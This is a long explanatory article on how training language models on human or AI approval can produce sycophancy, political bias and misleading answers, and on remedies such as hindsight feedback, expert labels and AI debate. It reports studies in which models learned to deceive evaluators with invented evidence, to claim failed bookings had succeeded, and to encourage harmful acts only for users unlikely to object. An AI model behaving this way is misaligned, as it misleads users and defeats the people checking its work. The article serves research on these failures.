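*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports another way a model can become sycophantic. When one model generates the preference data for training another, the second can become more likely to abandon its answers when challenged. This can happen even though the data is neutral, so removing flattering examples would not prevent it.

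*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to describe a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy and learns about the world from the responses to its own answers. If the model mostly agrees with people, the approval it receives seems to confirm that agreeing is correct, and the habit can become stable. In this account, changing the size of the rewards may not be enough to break the habit, because the model still treats approval as evidence of accuracy.

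### Political lean in reward models

A reward model can also favour one political side regardless of who is asking. This differs from sycophancy, which depends on the user's views, so a reward model can favour agreement with people on both sides of the same debate. The covariance result also applies to political lean, so a small difference in reward between left-leaning and right-leaning answers can become a large difference in what a model writes.

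*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) measured the political lean of three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

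To test whether subjective preferences caused the left lean, the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained one for each combination of three base model sizes and four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Eleven of the 12 models again favoured the left-leaning statements, and the lean usually increased with model size.

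The reward models' political bias also varied by topic. It favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean but did not identify the cause. The first was that the datasets contained political content. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more negations, which they checked by training a simple model that used only short sequences of words. Style might explain the result for the dataset of everyday facts, which AI models had written, but not for the other three.

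The experiment shows that a political lean can appear without any labels from people with political preferences, but it doesn't show that left-leaning positions are truer. Many political statements express priorities rather than facts, and a reward model trained on such datasets may learn quirks of the examples instead of truth in general. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for one side.

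#### Agreement with survey respondents

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used 493 questions from American opinion surveys to study whose opinions reward models favour. Seven public reward models scored every possible reply to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the replies of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They were also closer to people with incomes below $30,000, and to those who gave their party as "Other", than to people with more extreme ideologies. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group.

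These findings may not conflict with a left-leaning bias, because the two studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two statements scored higher, while Elle compared whole distributions of replies. A reward model that gives every reply a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, which would resemble a group with divided opinions more than one with strong shared views. This might explain why ideologically extreme groups ranked low, even if the reward models don't favor moderate views.

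#### Where the lean comes from

One explanation is that reward models inherit their political leanings from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the training datasets of open-source models contained more left-leaning than right-leaning content. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances, and in most cases the correlation was present before preference training. This is consistent with the lean in the truth-trained reward models, but a correlation can't establish the cause.

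In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The difference shrank with more preference data and largely disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two with that much data.

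The experiment shows that the same human choices can produce reward models with different values. It didn't measure party politics, so it doesn't prove that reward models inherit a political lean, though it makes that plausible.

Other evidence suggests that the later stages of training introduce bias. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. The models read about invented disputes between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly neutral about China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1.

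Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would be toward the developer's region about 6% of the time. The base models may also have had leanings that a multiple-choice question didn't reveal. Despite its title, the study didn't separate the effect of human preference data from that of other steps after pretraining, such as training on example answers.

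Both explanations could be true, since pretraining could give a model a political lean and later training could strengthen or reverse it. To measure how much raters contribute, researchers could have left-leaning and right-leaning raters judge the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model. If both reward models leaned the same way by the same amount, the raters' politics would be an unlikely cause.

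## What happened when models were trained on approval

Preference training can make a model more or less accurate, depending on what raters reward. In one of the first large tests, it made the model more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising, where replies should use only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

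Training on approval may have contributed little to the second improvement, because a version trained only to imitate the contractors' answers made things up even less often. GPT-3 also made many mistakes that a careful contractor could see, such as adding a detail that wasn't in the text. Later experiments tested what happens when mistakes are harder to spot.

### Evaluators with little time to check

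*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two difficult tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

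The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train another, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who tended to try two or three easy examples.

People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

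| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

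Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong so often that reversing every verdict would have been more accurate.

The evaluators were judging accuracy and had money at stake, so a taste for agreeable answers is unlikely to explain their judgments. Training seems to have made the wrong answers more believable. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument.

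Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote for them.

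Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding something other than correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the figures don't show how large the effect would be with today's models or with more time to check.

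### Claims about products

A model can also mislead people about facts it has been given. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an AI shopping assistant. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

In each scenario, a user wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or did not settle the question. The researchers compared a small Llama model with a version trained with RLHF in an earlier study to increase users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each version claimed that the product had the feature.

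| Information available to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common in the test, we can calculate how often the assistant's information supported its claims that a product had the feature. It supported 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. Satisfaction still rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top rating.

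To test whether the model could still identify the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They concluded that the main change was in how well its claims matched its beliefs, not in how accurate those beliefs were. Their "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between beliefs and claims, rose by 0.285. Part of that increase may come from the model answering yes so often, because a nearly constant answer can't correlate strongly with anything.

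Liang and colleagues also used an AI judge to count statements that were true but misleading, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that didn't mention its risks. These became much more common in the shopping scenarios, but only modestly so in a broader set of advice scenarios and on political questions. The counts are less reliable than the figures in the table above, because people who labelled the same material hardly agreed on what was misleading. For the table, the researchers compared claims with a list of product features, which leaves less room for interpretation.

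### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Companies could also train models directly to win customers or attention. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between two messages. One training method trained the models to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. The other also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful or unsupported content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task.

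The best-known result is that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Posts from the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of contests with posts from the untrained one, so the 7.5% is the number of percentage points above an even split. The 188.6% is a relative increase. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One of those posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

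The table gives the absolute rates for the method that used comments.

| Content that GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
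| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most by less than two percentage points. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation in posts, which fell even though its posts became more popular. The trained Llama still produced more disinformation than the trained Qwen, so the choice of model mattered more here than the training.

Some of the other headline pairs combine figures from different training runs. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. They also pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation.

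The results also depended on how the researchers simulated the audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77% with one training method and fell by 12% with the other.

For sales, the simulation predicted human preferences well. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate of 55.9%. The election and social media tasks had no such test, and real audiences for those may know some of the facts and punish a writer who gets them wrong. People checked only 20 of GPT-4o's labels for each type of content, too few to measure its error rate on something as rare as disinformation in these posts.

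### Training on users' thumbs

When companies train a model on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, the model may have information about the person who will rate its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model can learn from this. They repeatedly collected simulated users' ratings of a Llama model's replies and trained the model to produce more of what those users liked.

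In one scenario, users asked the model to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist. Some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded the model for giving it. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% couldn't correct the behaviour with their ratings, because they never saw it. The model could tell the groups apart from the descriptions of users in its prompts, even when those descriptions didn't mention that the 2% were gullible.

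Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity gave this model about the same scores as the original, probably because the test questions lacked those clues. Two remedies also worked poorly:

- Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

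A language model played the users in this experiment, and the researchers had told it to reward harmful replies in certain situations. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can do, not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues argue that the effect would occur even if only a small minority of users gave such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involving real users is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

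The thumbs data was one of several changes, along with new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs data, so how much of the problem came from approval is unknown. It also gave no figures showing how much sycophancy rose or whether factual accuracy fell.

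The company's checks before release included automated tests, a trial with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the automated tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded and was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things.

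Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its longer account, three days later, announced changes to how it approves models:

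- Sycophancy tests became part of the release process.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when user trials looked good.
- Staff would give more weight to hands-on testing, and some users could volunteer to try models early.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It said they are often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

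### AI judges with different instructions

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The judge isn't the person being flattered, but someone still has to tell it what a good answer is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much those instructions matter by training a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores.

They started with 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude write one scoring rubric that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The rubric that emphasised social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

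The researchers trained a separate copy of the model with each rubric, then tested all the copies on the same messages, about 3,300 in total. They measured how often each copy agreed with a claim it should have challenged.

| Judge's rubric | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Favoured the opposite | 36.93% |

The reported effect of 2.95 percentage points is the difference between the first and last rows. Emphasising a value added only about two points compared with the neutral rubric. The gap between the paired rubrics grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the largest gap, for supportiveness, was 5.98 points.

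The researchers had picked values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meaning rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not that a typical one does. It also used only one small model.

### Citations as approval

A citation is a kind of approval, usually from someone who knows more about the subject than a person pressing a thumbs-up button. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as training data in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers, they made about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more.

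The most accurate model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the correct paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 83.1% on papers published after its training period. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training.

These results show that a paper's reception is fairly predictable from its abstract, but not that a model can recognise correct research, because the answer key records which paper other researchers cited more. People cite papers because they are useful, because the topic is fashionable, or to dispute them. An abstract also rarely contains enough detail to check a result. In one example, the model explained its choice by the papers' topics, practical relevance and likely citation momentum, which are sensible clues to popularity.

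Tong and colleagues then used this model as the reward to train another model to propose research ideas. The trained model's ideas beat those of the untrained version in comparisons of potential impact. The researchers don't claim that the ideas are more likely to work. A model trained this way could learn to propose better research or to write abstracts that sound like highly cited ones, and the comparisons can't fully distinguish between the two.

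### Current models

Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has relied more on standards that don't depend on whether users are pleased. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reports that an October 2025 update reduced unsuitable responses by 65% to 80%. This work concerns emotional support more than factual accuracy.

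OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in cases that users had flagged. Using feedback this way is safer than using it as a reward, because complaints are used only to choose which answers to examine, not to decide whether they were wrong. The chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have no section named after sycophancy, though tests with other names may cover some of the same behaviour.

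Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinates less. But it gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Companies therefore need to measure needless criticism as well as flattery, since reducing one could increase the other.

The company reports use different tests, which makes it hard to compare models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the same messages to 14 models from five companies and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not newer ones such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

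All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the researchers put a short profile of the user just before the message. The average increase was 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The results show that a model can become more sycophantic without further training, just from having information about the user. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these rates don't measure how often the models mislead real users.

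## Choosing the question, the rater and the moment of rating

Companies and websites that collect approval can ask separately whether an answer is true, choose different raters, give raters better ways to check the answer, or wait to collect ratings until people have seen what the answer led to.

### Separate questions for truth and approval

Many Republicans would have considered sharing the caravan headline though they did not believe it, which shows that asking separately about accuracy can reveal knowledge that a general vote hides.

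LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, has offered two votes on each comment since 2022. Readers use the first, called karma, to show whether they want more comments like it, and this affects the comment's visibility and its author's standing on the site. They use the second to show whether they agree with the comment, which doesn't affect visibility or standing. A reader can therefore reward a careful argument while marking its conclusion as wrong.

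Agreement votes are only a rough judgment of accuracy. A comment may make five claims but gets one agreement score, and "agree" can mean "this happened to me too". Established users can also cast stronger votes, so the total doesn't show how many people agreed.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted the same design, comments with high karma also tend to have high agreement scores. One possible cause is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of particular qualities. But readers may also find true comments more useful, and a comment with more readers collects more votes of both kinds. Neither forum has an answer key, so the votes can't show how closely agreement tracks accuracy.

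#### Several scores for each AI answer

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets apply the same idea to AI training. Annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports how closely the other four correlate with helpfulness in the first two datasets.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
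| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.94, correctness and helpfulness scores share about 89% of their variance, so the second score adds little. Annotators may be refusing to call a wrong answer helpful, which is what a company would want, or they may be giving high correctness scores to answers they like. The correctness score also covers completeness, which brings it closer to helpfulness by definition. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the correctness scores with an answer key, or change an answer's tone and see whether its correctness score changes. Hosking and colleagues found that people missed more errors in assertive answers, which suggests that the score would sometimes change.

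Educators' ratings of tutors on four qualities were also correlated in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), either because of how the qualities were defined or because of how the educators perceived them. AI annotators have halo effects too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that naming a famous backer, such as Elon Musk, shifted an AI's ratings of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points.

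A small halo can decide the result when raters are unsure which answer is true. In the knuckle example, which uses invented numbers, raters gave 2 points for truth and 1 point per unit of agreeableness, so the endorsement won by 4 points to 3. Suppose that asking about accuracy cuts the value of agreeableness to a quarter of a point per unit. If raters know which answer is true, the correction wins by 2.25 points to 1. If they think the correction is 60% likely to be true and the endorsement 40%, the endorsement still wins, by 1.8 points to 1.45.

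Collecting more scores doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better answer higher, the five-attribute model scored 92.4 and the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0. On the test's mathematics and coding questions, which have right answers, the two models scored 95.1 and 95.8 respectively.

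Nvidia also had annotators explain their choices. The preprint *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% of the explanations contained a word from a list associated with correctness, though the list included "complete" and "understanding". The instructions told annotators to focus on substance, which gave them a reason not to mention style. Wu's swapped answers are another reason to treat such explanations with caution.

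### Experts, panels and independent labellers

Experts can catch errors that most laypeople share, but they are expensive and slow. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a common alternative in medicine, in which non-experts label images with help from an AI. Researchers may then score these labels against the same public dataset that was used to train the AI. The AI is likely to reproduce any errors in that dataset, and an annotator who copies them is marked correct. The study therefore also scored its annotators against a consensus of radiologists. A company that uses non-experts to save money still needs some expert labels to find the errors they miss.

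Agreement between raters is easier to check, but it can mislead. Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of answers. Agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pairs that still divided people or had no clear winner. This filtering makes the data more consistent, but it may discard the judgment of the only person who checked the facts.

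*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread an answer. Those who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more, probably because they were undecided. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show that rereading made annotators more accurate.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative panels to capture people's objections to inappropriate agreement. Such panels are a good way to learn what a population values, but on factual questions they also reflect its misconceptions.

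#### The self-agreement conjecture

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the person who wrote a prompt may be the wrong person to rate the answers. Raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and a user who states a misconception usually holds it. The researchers conjecture that training on such users' ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent labellers.

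Suppose that people who think cracking your knuckles causes arthritis choose the answer that says it does 80% of the time, and that everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder.

| Who rates the answers | Votes for the endorsement | Bradley-Terry lead of the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| The users who stated the belief | 80% | +1.39 |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom hold the belief | 40% | −0.41 |
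| Independent raters, 60% of whom hold the belief | 60% | +0.41 |

With these numbers, independent labelling reverses the reward only if fewer than 40% of the raters hold the belief, so it helps more with rare misconceptions than with popular ones.

The conjecture remains untested, though some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fit it. In Chatbot Arena, where voters write the messages, the margin for the more agreeable answer was 7.8% when the user's claim had low stakes and 16.3% when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, where crowd workers imagined being the user, the margin was 12.5% at low stakes and 2.9% at high stakes. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to have both the people who wrote the messages and independent labellers judge the same pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model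 on each group's labels.

Even if the conjecture is right, independent labellers may not know what the user wanted, which matters for requests such as a wedding speech. A company could have users judge whether an answer met their needs and independent labellers judge whether it was true.

### Sources and AI assistance

Raters with more time and access to sources can check claims instead of guessing, as the experiments with news articles showed. AI can speed up the search, but it can also pass its mistakes on to the rater.

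In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters recruited online to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. They then compared these judgments with labels from more careful human raters. Individual judgments matched these labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority judgment of about five raters matched them 80.6% of the time. An AI that searched the web matched them 87.7% of the time.

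The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence, getting 60.5% right compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences.

They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table covers the 280 difficult sentences.

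| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Seeing the verdict helped most when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly raise average accuracy. Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that did, raising it to 73.3%. Another group saw two complete AI arguments for opposite verdicts and did about as well as people without help.

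In a follow-up, majorities of people who saw the evidence were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practised raters scored 82.7% on all the sentences without help. Seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult ones, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

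Other studies also found that people rely on an AI's suggestions. Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) adopted many of the labels an AI proposed, which makes the AI look better if researchers later test it against the annotators' labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's readings of emissions tables. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's errors. Requiring people to correct the errors they found raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

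*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found that AI advice generally made people more accurate at judging claims, but that its rhetorical style affected their confidence. A company that gives more weight to confident raters could therefore reward advice for its style.

AI critiques, in which a model points out faults in an answer, have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, did this better than individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

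#### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. This is meant to give each system a reason to expose the other's false claims, a protection the judge lacks when hearing from a single adviser.

In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help judges. By 2024, other experiments had found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently otherwise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on questions where people already had strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles.

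*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human participants. The 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

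| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debates were statistically significant, so the judges had clearly improved on a poor start. But they may not have been much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The percentages imply only about 92 individual judges, which gives the 57.6% a margin of error of ten points. The judges' lead over people with a single adviser was nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. Debate looks promising on this evidence, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

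Group votes were the most accurate, and letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judgments made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judgments.

Debate did not help AI judges as reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Gemma 3 4B's, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. So a company that tests debate with people can't assume an AI judge will do as well.

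Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. In another experiment, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Feedback after the consequences

People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, when they can only predict whether it will help them. The answer itself can distort that prediction. A shopper who is wrongly told that a camera is waterproof may give the assistant five stars and discover the error only after taking the camera swimming. With hindsight feedback, the shopper rates the assistant after finding out what happened.

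Suppose an assistant always tells shoppers that a product has the feature they want, and this is true 40% of the time. If shoppers give five stars when they believe they are getting what they want, immediate ratings average 5. If disappointed buyers would later give one star, hindsight ratings average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. An assistant that answers "I don't know" and gets three stars scores lower than the first on immediate ratings but higher on hindsight ratings.

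Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so in 2025 Kaiqu Liang (lead author of *Machine Bullshit*) and colleagues proposed simulating them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a plausible outcome before they rate the assistant. In shopping scenarios, an assistant trained on these hindsight ratings was more truthful and left customers better off than one trained on immediate ratings. The hindsight version also did better in a study with human participants.

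The method depends on a realistic simulation. If the simulator shares the assistant's false belief, the simulated outcome will seem to confirm it. Real outcomes can mislead too, because good advice sometimes ends badly. Averaging many cases reduces the effect of luck, but only if users can recognise the outcome and connect it to the advice. For example, someone who stops cracking their knuckles on a chatbot's advice and never develops arthritis may wrongly credit the advice.

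### The cost of better labels

Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 25 judgments an hour when they checked all the sentences without help. At 5.5 judgments per sentence, each sentence took about 13 minutes of paid time. Checking a ten-sentence answer this way would take over two hours, whereas choosing the nicer of two answers may take a minute or two.

Difficult sentences took longer. People who saw the AI's evidence completed about 15 judgments an hour, and each sentence received about 6.4 judgments, so each sentence took about 26 minutes. At these speeds, using people only for the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI is unsure, still takes much less time than checking all 1,918 without help, about 120 hours compared with about 420. This comparison leaves out the cost of running the AI, which produced 50 verdicts per sentence. It also assumes that the AI is usually unsure when it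 is wrong, because people don't check the sentences where it is confident.

Experts charge more per hour, a debate in Carro's format gives the judge up to 600 words to read, and real hindsight feedback may take weeks to arrive. Adding an accuracy question is easy by comparison, but the answer is of little use if the rater has no way to check the facts.

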